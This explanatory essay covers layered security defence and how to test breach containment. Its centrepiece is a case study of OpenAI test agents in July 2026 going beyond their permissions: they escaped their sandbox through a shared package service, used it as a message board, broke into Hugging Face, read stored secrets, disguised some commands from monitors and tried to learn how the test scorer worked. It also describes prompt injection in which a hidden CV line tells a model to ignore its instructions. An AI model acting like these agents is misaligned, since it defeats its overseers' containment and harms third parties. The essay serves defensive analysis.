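# Layered defence that assumes each layer can fail, and how to verify that it contains a breach

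## What layered defence is and what AI changes

Layered defence, also called defence in depth, means putting several safeguards between an attacker or a hazard and the thing that needs protection, so that one failure does not by itself cause a loss. Reactor designers, hospital managers and network engineers rely on it. A *layer* is one safeguard that can by itself stop, detect or limit an attack. A layer *misses* when it lets through something it should have stopped, and a *joint miss* is a case that every layer in the stack misses. Extra layers help only to the extent that they miss different things. It also matters whether an attacker who gets past one layer meets another barrier or has access to everything.

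### Origins

The term "defence in depth" comes from military strategy, where it means spreading units over successive positions well behind the front. If every unit is on the front line, an enemy who breaks through can surround the defenders and cut off their supplies. When the units are spread out, the attacker loses momentum while gaining ground, and the defender has time to prepare a counter-attack. At Kursk in the Second World War, the Red Army drew the German offensive into several prepared lines, which the Germans never fully penetrated. The delay was useful because the Red Army had forces ready, which then counter-attacked.

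Nuclear engineers took up the concept in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). They first thought of physical barriers, which in a water-cooled reactor are the fuel material, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment structure. Barriers alone proved insufficient because they need protection too. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes three levels in early practice: cautious design, control of operation, and safety systems for accidents that the designers had foreseen. The list later grew to five levels, which the IAEA first described in 1988, according to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017).

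| Level | Objective | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents foreseen in the design | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management |
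| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response |

Each level is designed on the assumption that the one before it has failed. The advisory group put prevention first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. But it also held that it would contradict the whole approach to drop the off-site emergency plans because the first four levels should work. Having several safeguards also doesn't justify running the plant with one of them missing.

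The group called the independence of the levels a key element and gave fire as an example of a threat to it. A fire can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail together because of something they share. The remedy is to prevent and detect fires, and to build separate fire zones so that one fire cannot reach both copies of a safety system.

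In most severe reactor accidents, the group observed, a substantial time passes between the first fault and the point at which staff can no longer save the core. Physical limits on heat and water create this delay. Network defenders have no such physical guarantee of time to respond, and an intruder may need very little time.

Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying the military strategy to networks, and the US Department of Defense directed its use across the department's own systems. In *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper that cites a glossary from September 2000, the NSA argued that even the best security products have weaknesses, so it is "only a matter of time" before an adversary finds one. It therefore recommended placing several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each posing a different obstacle and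 able to detect as well as protect. Its example was two firewalls (filters on network traffic), one at the outer boundary and one further in, both coupled with intrusion detection. But if both firewalls run the same software, they may not pose different obstacles, because one flaw could open both.

The theory also changes when the threat is a human adversary. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, which deals with guarding nuclear sites against intruders, treats the successive barriers of physical protection as dependent on one another. The barriers detect or delay intruders, and both functions need a response. As in military defence, the delay has to last until the response arrives, so a fence that holds an intruder for ten minutes is useful if guards arrive in eight.

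### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of layered defence comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. He developed it over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). In Reason's *Human error* (2000), each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are its weaknesses, and unlike the holes in real cheese they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but when the holes in many slices line up for a moment, the hazard can reach the victim.

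Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or an understaffed ward, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, and may lie dormant for years. Latent conditions deserve more attention here because a single one can open holes in several slices, as when an understaffed ward skips its first check and hurries its second.

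This is the model's weak point, or at least the weak point of how people read it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) described the holes as opening and closing at random, although Reason himself had written that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to fall into recurrent patterns. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example. Hospitals have three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. The X-ray is marked with the side, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and both are reviewed in the operating room. In an emergency, a hurried technician may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon first arrives, and there may be no time for the review, so a single event weakens all three checks. AHRQ gives no count of such cases but calls them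 distressingly common. They can cause large errors in calculations of how likely all the layers are to fail together.

The assumption of randomness fails altogether with an attacker, who, unlike a hazard, looks for holes. An *adaptive attacker* learns how the layers behave and changes the attack to fit. Reason described the alignment of holes as momentary, but an adaptive attacker works to bring it about and can then use it again.

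Perneger also surveyed 85 people, mostly in health policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. Sixty-one agreed that a slice stands for a barrier that protects patients from harm, but only 14 agreed that a slice can also be a procedure that softens the consequences of an error. The figures are rough because the respondents were volunteers and the answers were marked against Perneger's own reading of the model. Still, the gap is wide, and people seem to think of layers as ways to prevent trouble and forget the ones that limit the damage afterwards.

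### Preventing, detecting, limiting and recovering

A complete stack does four different jobs. For example, suppose a small office keeps its customer records on one server, and an attacker has bought a clerk's password.

The first job is prevention. The login system requires a known device as well as a password, so it blocks the attacker's laptop. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) describes nearly the same case. But if the attacker takes over the clerk's own laptop through a malicious web page, the password and the device are both genuine, and prevention fails.

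Detection comes next. Monitoring software raises an alert because an account that normally opens a dozen records a day has requested thousands. The alert arrives on Friday evening, and nobody reads it until Monday.

Limits on access contain the damage even before Monday. The clerk's account can open only one branch's records, and the network blocks the laptop from connecting to any other server, so the attacker gets only that branch's customer records. These limits were in place before the attack began, so they still work when detection has failed.

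Staff then recover by wiping the laptop, resetting the password, restoring any altered files from a backup and informing the customers. Recovery can repair damaged files, but it cannot undo the theft of a copy, so protecting a secret depends mostly on limiting the breach.

The office incident was a *breach*, meaning that an attacker, or an AI agent acting outside its task, got past at least one layer. *Containment* means keeping a breach within a stated boundary, loss and time after a layer has failed. Defenders need to state all three in advance. Somebody can check a claim such as "one branch's records, for at most an hour". The office breach would have stayed within that boundary but exceeded the time limit.

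### Assume breach and zero trust

*Assume breach* means designing and testing systems as if an attacker already has a position inside. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* argues that firms should keep trying to prevent breaches, but that prevention is not enough, so they should also plan as though one has happened or is about to. Microsoft now lists assume breach among the three principles of zero trust, a wider approach to security. The other two are checking every request explicitly and giving each user the least access they need. Engineers apply assume breach by dividing up access and shrinking the "blast radius", the damage that one break-in can do.

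Zero trust is a reaction against the perimeter, the single strong boundary around an office network. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, explains that once attackers are through the perimeter, nothing hinders their movement from one machine to the next. NIST compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint into a boarding area. Everyone there is trusted equally, and the checkpoint cannot control what they do next. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to each resource, so that the area behind each one, where people are trusted without further checks, is as small as possible.

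When the clerk in the office asks for a record, an enforcement point in front of the server holds the request. A policy engine checks who is asking, which device they are using, whether it has its security updates, and what the rules allow. If the policy engine approves the request, a third component opens a connection for that session. The approval covers only the resource requested.

In its 2021 guidance, the NSA judged older designs, including those with "multiple layers of disjointed security technologies", unable to meet the threats of the time. The agency had earlier recommended layers, and the two positions are consistent if the fault lies in layers that all face outwards. Zero trust has its own weakness, because every request depends on the policy engine. A component that every layer relies on is a strong candidate for a common-cause failure, and NIST lists subversion of the decision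 process among the threats to a zero-trust system.

These documents contain little evidence for the benefits. The NSA describes a hijacked laptop and concludes that under zero trust "damage is limited". The scenario is a convincing account of the mechanism, but it includes no measurements of damage in a real network.

### Two threats from AI

AI adds to the problem from outside and from inside. From outside, an attacker can use AI to try many paths quickly and with little effort. The NSA's early case for layers was partly that enough obstacles would raise the attacker's risk of detection and make success "unaffordable". Software that can probe a system, read the error messages and keep trying reduces the effort needed to get past those obstacles. Layers that mainly make an attack tedious lose the most value, while those that remove a path altogether, for example by leaving out a network connection,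 lose much less. But repeated probing also gives defenders more chances to detect the attack, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the system first.

The inside threat is the AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending mail or running code. An agent already has real permissions behind the perimeter. It may exceed its task without an attacker, for example by using a password it finds to get round an obstacle. OpenAI's test agents got past several layers in July 2026. An outsider may also take control of an agent through what it reads, which is called *prompt injection*.

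Prompt injection can manipulate a recruiter's screening tool. The developer tells the model to score each CV against the job requirements, but one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model does so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this is so hard to fix. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part.

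David C concluded that developers will quite possibly never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He offered no proof, but he advises security teams to treat it as a lasting risk that no product can remove. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data, and he cites work by Microsoft in which marking untrusted text made attacks harder. He was least impressed by filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. The software company Red Hat takes a similar view of filters in *Beyond guardrails*, calling them "at best a safety net". A small filtering model may fail to decode an instruction hidden in a puzzle or a role-play that the larger model behind it will decode and follow. A filter as capable as the model it guards makes every request slower and more expensive.

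The layer that prevents prompt injection will sometimes fail, and the design has to assume this from the start. David C recommends ordinary, rule-based restrictions on what the system can do, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools the firm would give a stranger. A malicious email may still fool the model, but the model would have little to misuse. The rule makes the assistant less useful, since it could read a supplier's invoice but not pay it, and David C accepts that some jobs may be unsuitable for language models at all.

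### From a design to a measurement

To test whether such restrictions hold in a particular system, testers need a *security invariant*, a statement about the system that must always be true and that a test can prove false. One example is "this workload cannot reach the internet", where a workload is a program or job running on the organisation's machines. This example concerns *egress*, the traffic leaving a protected environment for an outside network. Testers can check the invariant under normal conditions and then under *fault injection*, where they deliberately disable or corrupt one part to see how the rest behaves.

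A *checklist audit*, by contrast, is a periodic review of whether listed controls exist and whether people follow them. The office above could pass one on Friday afternoon. In *continuous adversarial testing*, people or AI agents repeatedly try to break the security invariants of the system as it now runs. They repeat the attempts to catch a *regression*, a change that breaks a protection that used to work.

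Microsoft makes a related case for an "assume breach" approach. Code reviews and security testing help prevent breaches, while simulated break-ins let a company practise its response and measure how well it works. The claim to test, then, is that defenders should design for the failure of a layer and measure how well the system contains a breach.

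## How OpenAI's test agents got past several layers in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were working on a set of hacking exercises, and many looked outside the test for a way to pass.

Both companies published technical accounts that let readers follow the agents from one barrier to the next. The fullest is OpenAI's report, released in August 2026. It is a company's account of its own failure, and outsiders have checked only part of the story. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and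 reasoning. They did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies or check the claims in its report.

### The test and its missing safeguards

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each exercise the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 exercises, out of 898 in total, and that group made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, also took part.

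The version customers use runs behind several layers that OpenAI left out of the test. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within set limits, and a second model can review risky actions before they run. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, and the classifiers would have made the scores misleadingly low.

That reason does not explain why another layer, chain-of-thought monitoring, was missing. In this kind of monitoring, software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works and flags signs of misconduct. It can watch a test without lowering the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. Its earlier efforts had concentrated on coding. The lack of monitoring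 therefore looks like a gap in coverage rather than something the test required.

### The barriers around the test

Each run had its own container, a closed-off workspace for one job, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The agents still had to install software packages, which OpenAI supplied through Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. Many runs shared this service, and it could reach the internet.

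| Barrier at OpenAI | Purpose | Did it hold? | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate container for each run | Keep agents apart from one another and from the systems around them | No. Agents exchanged messages through the package service, and on 9 July two of them gained root (full control) on the virtual machine around their container | Outbound network controls |
| Shared credential for the package service | Let runs install packages | No. Agents used it to leave messages in May and turned it into administrator access on 26 June | Control of the package service |
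| Outbound network controls | Stop runs from connecting to the internet directly | Yes, against a direct attempt on 9 July, but agents went round them through the package service | The internet |
| Package service | Deliver software so that runs need no internet connection | No. Agents made it contact outside sites for them | The internet |
| Separation from OpenAI's other research systems | Keep a compromised run away from the machines and secrets around it | No. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of connected machines | 956 stored secrets |

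The package service contributed to all of these failures. It connected agents that were supposed to be separate, accepted the same credential from many of them, and gave them a way around the network controls. This is a common-cause failure, and finding such shared components before an attacker does requires a separate method.

OpenAI had network controls as a second layer beyond the sandbox, or isolated environment. When an agent with full control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly, these controls blocked it. That was the attack their designers had in mind, but the controls did not stop an agent that went through the package service, which had its own internet connection. CyberScoop's *What the Hugging Face breach reveals about defense in the age of agentic AI* is therefore not quite right about OpenAI when it argues that the sandbox was the only boundary at both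 companies.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. A test in which the package service behaved properly would probably have missed the problem.

### Warnings from May to July

The first warning came more than six weeks before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent could supply it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were using the package service to reach the internet. That same day, agents in an unrelated run reached it through a separate web gateway and used credentials they had found online to write files to Hugging Face. Around this time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden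 internet access. The leaders who handled the security incident in July still did not see the message board's significance.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The detection layer had worked and the diagnosis was correct, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before, and responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

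Responders discovered the breach because heavy traffic from the agents had made the service unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring the service, they found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaws they knew about. These repairs dealt with the faults the agents had already used, but many runs still shared one service that could reach the internet.

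Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after it came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which worked without the credential that OpenAI had removed.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. A check that day of the invariant "test runs cannot reach the internet" might well have passed.

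### The barriers at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. Its summary, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first took over a program run by another cloud company's customer and used it as an outside base. They then attacked Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets, which runs on many production machines called workers.

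| Barrier at Hugging Face | Purpose | Did it hold? | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User credentials | Let only account holders upload or change files | No. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset | The dataset-processing system |
| Dataset processing | Read uploaded files safely | No. On 11 July agents began running their own code, eventually on 41 production workers | Credentials held on the workers |
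| Isolation of each worker | Keep a compromised worker from controlling the machine beneath it | No. Agents gained root on at least one machine | The surrounding clusters |
| Cluster permissions | Limit what each worker can see and change | Partly. They refused some requests from one GPT-5.6 agent, but other agents gained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster | Credentials for databases, messaging and the private network |
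| Private network around the source code | Keep outsiders away from the code | No. Agents joined it with a stolen credential and downloaded four private code repositories | The software release process |
| Release process | Keep unapproved code from reaching users | No altered code was released | Public models and packages |

The agents went from running code on one worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Passing each layer gave them credentials for the next. The layers were separate pieces of software, but they depended on one another through the secrets stored on the workers.

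The last row does not prove that a barrier stopped the agents. On 13 July they modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to change it, which triggered an automatic run of the repository's checks. The proposal ended without a merge or a release, and Hugging Face later verified that its published software was clean. But as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the fact that no unauthorised package shipped does not mean that nobody had the access to change one.

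Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the hacking exercises. The agents could probably have taken much more with the access they had. The loss seems to have stayed small mainly because of what they were looking for. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already had their flags but believed the scorer would disqualify them for cheating, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for.

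Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but late. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security signals and connects related ones. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful path. So when a layer blocks most attempts, the signals from those failures can hide the attempt that gets through. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to page a responder within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week.

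The responders then tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would usually take.

### Detection and shutdown at OpenAI

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

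At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By 14:43 the agents had already read 956 stored secrets, and at 15:59 they gained root access on a machine beneath their containers. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. If those credentials allowed changes to the sensors, the agents could have weakened the layer that had detected their activity.

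A second internal model regained administrator access to the package service that day using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of its storage. OpenAI dates the theft of the signing key to 13 July, a week after the cleanup that followed the first compromise, so the material more likely came from agents that nobody had noticed yet. The engineer Marius Horatau (2026) instead blames that cleanup in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*.

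OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, but Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them in the breach of Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the package service and initially denied all outbound traffic from the research containers. It reported that the research models were shut down by 23 July, and it stopped the related training on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version still running.

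### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new design puts two separate network controls around high-risk runs, one for the sandbox and one for the whole cluster. As with the NSA's two firewalls, the second adds little if it shares software, settings or administrators with the first. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services, which addresses the package service more directly than the network controls do.

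High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, which separate it from the host more strongly than containers do. This is a sensible extra layer, but on 9 July agents had already gained root on a virtual machine that was running a container. What agents can reach from inside a virtual machine therefore matters at least as much as running the code in one.

OpenAI is also building tools for its own models to continuously run adversarial tests on the research environment. It says it is doing this because environments change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine into a gap.

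OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that it is a false alarm.

On 27 June the responders knew that the alert was genuine and still let the run continue. Under the new 30-minute rule, a genuine alert would lead to a pause by default if it counted as severe, though OpenAI is still working out which behaviour falls into which class. If a similar rule had applied on 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets.

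OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though a page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The company made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour and then judging them against the same incident. A fair test would use behaviour that nobody had tuned the monitors to find, and would also count false alarms.

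The records a monitor reads may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in its products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But the experiments measured how often the models try to break out, and they provide little evidence about whether the environment would contain a model that tried.

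### A new kind of attacker or an ordinary mistake

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. It concludes that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that limited human attention will slow it down. The term "collective" fits what Wijk and colleagues found. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. Some agents refused to take part. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the scale.

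This reading explains the pace of the attack, because an agent that failed could leave what it had learned for the next one, which then didn't have to start from nothing. It also helps explain how the agents found unknown flaws in two companies' systems and got back on the internet so soon after the rebuild.

Horatau considers the incident an ordinary isolation failure. Engineers who build sandboxes, for example in web browsers, have long designed them on the assumption that breaches will happen. OpenAI ran models trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities alongside a service that had a route to the internet. All of the models could write to this service, and many accessed it with the same credential. Horatau points out that the first message board required no hacking. He thinks most of what OpenAI describes as the models' capability came from the models and their environment together.

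His account explains how the agents became a collective and why the July repairs failed. It is the better guide to what went wrong inside OpenAI, whose own remedies largely follow it. It also fits part of the Hugging Face breach, since that company processed strangers' files on workers that held valuable credentials. But many organisations live with mistakes like these for years. Here they led to a breach of two companies because the agents could try thousands of paths in a few days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta also later reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

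Neither reading explains the decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) focus on those decisions in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They describe 64 days of operational failures, from the first sighting on 26 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, and warn that calling the agents rogue could help OpenAI avoid responsibility. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating.

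Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. They are right that OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any of these points. Keeping the agents contained while they ran was harder. OpenAI tried on 5 and 6 July, and its repairs held for less than two days.

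## Stating what must stay contained and finding what the layers share

Before testing containment, a team has to write down what an attacker must never achieve, because no test can disprove the claim "we have layers". The team then has to map which layers stand in the attacker's way and what those layers have in common. Such a map would have shown OpenAI's shared package service next to several layers.

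### Writing an invariant that can fail

A loosely worded invariant can seem to hold only because nobody knows what would count as a failure. For example, an online shop's developers might use an AI coding agent to fix bugs in one repository (a project's store of code), where it runs commands and proposes changes. The agent has no reason to read the shop's database of customer records. A manager might write, "The agent runs in a secure sandbox and cannot leak sensitive data." A testable version has to specify five things.

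| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Sensitive data | Customer records, including any copies |
| Starting position | A hacker | An attacker who dictates every command the agent tries to run |
| Boundary | Our systems | The shop's own network |
| Largest acceptable loss | As little as possible | The contents of the one repository the agent is working on, and no customer records |
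| Time allowed | A prompt response | The agent loses all access within 30 minutes of its first attempt to reach anything else |

A tester can now plant marked fake records in the database, issue commands in the agent's place and try to get a record out. The invariant is false if a marked record turns up on an outside machine or if the agent still has access after 31 minutes.

An invariant written on the assume-breach principle has to hold even when an attacker has already fooled the agent, so a model's resistance to attack doesn't count as containment. That resistance sometimes fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark of malicious instructions, and that the figure rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

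Designing for a hostile agent also covers cases with no attacker, because a limit on what the agent's commands can reach works the same way whatever the reason for the command. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox just to complete a task, and careless users can give an agent harmful instructions.

Invariants about a model's behaviour are much weaker than invariants about what it can access. Securosis' *AI Security Invariants* includes the rule that a company's AI system must not reveal credentials even if asked, but says that such a rule holds only probabilistically. Software can formally verify what an access policy permits. So the shop should write "the agent's machine holds no credential that opens the customer database" rather than "the agent never reveals credentials". A tester can search the machine for credentials, but can't prove that the model will refuse the next request,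 however many it has already refused.

### Listing the routes and what each layer depends on

The mapping starts with a list of every route from the starting position to the asset. The shop's agent can run commands, read files, fetch web pages and install packages. It also writes code that will later run on the shop's servers, next to the database, where none of the limits on the agent apply. The notes it saves between sessions are another route, because the agent rereads any malicious text in them each time it starts.

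Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven parts, which can serve as a checklist for the less obvious routes: the underlying model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its dealings with other agents, outside suppliers, and governance. Chu argues that a control on one part cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a scanner for incoming web pages won't detect a false entry that has been in the agent's memory for weeks. This argument applies only to detecting attacks that stay within one part. A network block can still limit the damage from an attack that began in memory.

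Next to each route, the team lists the layers an attacker would have to pass. For each layer it then records what the layer needs in order to work and who can change it. The entries should cover:

- credentials and administrators
- network services
- the configuration pipeline, meaning the system that distributes settings
- the vendor
- the underlying AI model, if there is one

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a systematic way to use such entries. It starts with categories of shared cause, such as manufacturer, location, maintenance and energy source. The analyst gives every component a code for each category. A valve labelled MV2-183, for instance, has codes 1, 8 and 3 in the first, second and third categories. A computer then searches for combinations of component failures that would bring down the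 system and in which all the components have the same code in at least one category. People then judge which of these combinations need action, which the handbook calls the hardest and slowest step. For a network, "location" could become the host machine and "manufacturer" the software vendor.

The search skips any combination in which one member has a different code. This makes sense for a power plant, where a flood that disables three of four pumps leaves one running. But an attacker who defeats three of four layers with one stolen password has only one left to defeat, so a security team should also flag partial overlaps.

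The team also has to decide where the map ends. Vesely and colleagues note that an analyst could treat a telephone as just the instrument on the desk or as part of a system with the wall socket, the lines outside and the national network. If the bell is too quiet, it is enough to study the instrument, but static on the line calls for a wider boundary. For containment, a reasonable rule is to follow each dependency until it reaches something the attacker could not influence from the starting position.

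### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree turns these lists into a diagram of which combinations of failures cause the loss. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, engineers at Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the 1981 handbook as the leading technical source on the method.

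The analyst puts the unwanted outcome at the top of the tree and works down to basic events, which are failures that the tree doesn't break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. Layers on the same route go under this gate because the attacker has to pass all of them. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs, so this gate joins separate routes, since the attacker needs only one.

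A *cut set* is a group of basic events that together cause the outcome at the top. It is a *minimal cut set* if every event in it is necessary. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate this with a computer that has two processors and can run on either. The failure of both processors is a minimal cut set. But both processors draw on one power supply, so the failure of that supply is a minimal cut set by itself, and adding a third processor on the same supply would not protect the computer against it.

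Analysts usually rank minimal cut sets by size, smallest first. Vesely and colleagues explain that if each component fails about one time in a thousand, a set with one member has a probability of about one in a thousand, a set with two about one in a million, and a set with three about one in a billion. Under a common design rule, no single failure may bring down the system. In a fault tree, this means that every minimal cut set has at least two members, which anyone can check without knowing any probabilities.

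The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, and the handbook warns that the true figures may be much higher. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The correct result is 0.1, but multiplying gives 0.01. A team could make this mistake by entering one administrator account under two names.

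Size is a rougher guide when there is an attacker, because two layers that often miss may be easier to beat than one that rarely misses.

### A coding agent with four layers

Suppose the shop puts four layers between its coding agent and the outside world, and lists what each depends on.

| Layer | Intended effect | Failure | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | A second model checks each command before it runs | R: it approves a harmful command | Vendor, underlying model, its instructions, administrator account |
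| Sandbox | Commands can reach only the repository | S: a command reaches the host machine and the shop's network | Host machine, settings file, administrator account |
| Limited credential | The agent's login opens one repository | C: the login also opens the customer database | Login service, administrator account |
| Outbound filter | Traffic can go only to approved addresses | F: customer records reach an outside address | Host machine, list of addresses, administrator account |

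On the main route, the attacker must get a harmful command past the reviewer, break out of the sandbox, open the database and send the records through the filter. The tree has one AND gate and one minimal cut set, {R, S, C, F}. The design looks very strong if judged by the size of that set.

However, the same administrator account appears in all four rows. Whoever controls it can tell the reviewer to approve everything, switch off the sandbox, extend the credential to the database and add an address to the filter. Let A be the event that the attacker gains this account. Following the method that Ruijters and Stoelinga describe for common causes, the analyst replaces each layer's failure with an OR gate that combines it with A:

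(R or A) and (S or A) and (C or A) and (F or A)

If A occurs, all four brackets are true. If it doesn't, all four layers have to fail separately. The expression therefore simplifies to:

A or (R and S and C and F)

The minimal cut sets are now {A} and {R, S, C, F}, so the four-layer design has a single point of failure. Suppose that each layer independently misses one attack in ten and that the attacker gains the account in one attack in a hundred. Including the account in the tree raises the loss rate from one attack in 10,000 to about one in 100. A fifth layer managed from the same account would barely change that figure.

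The host machine is another shared dependency. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

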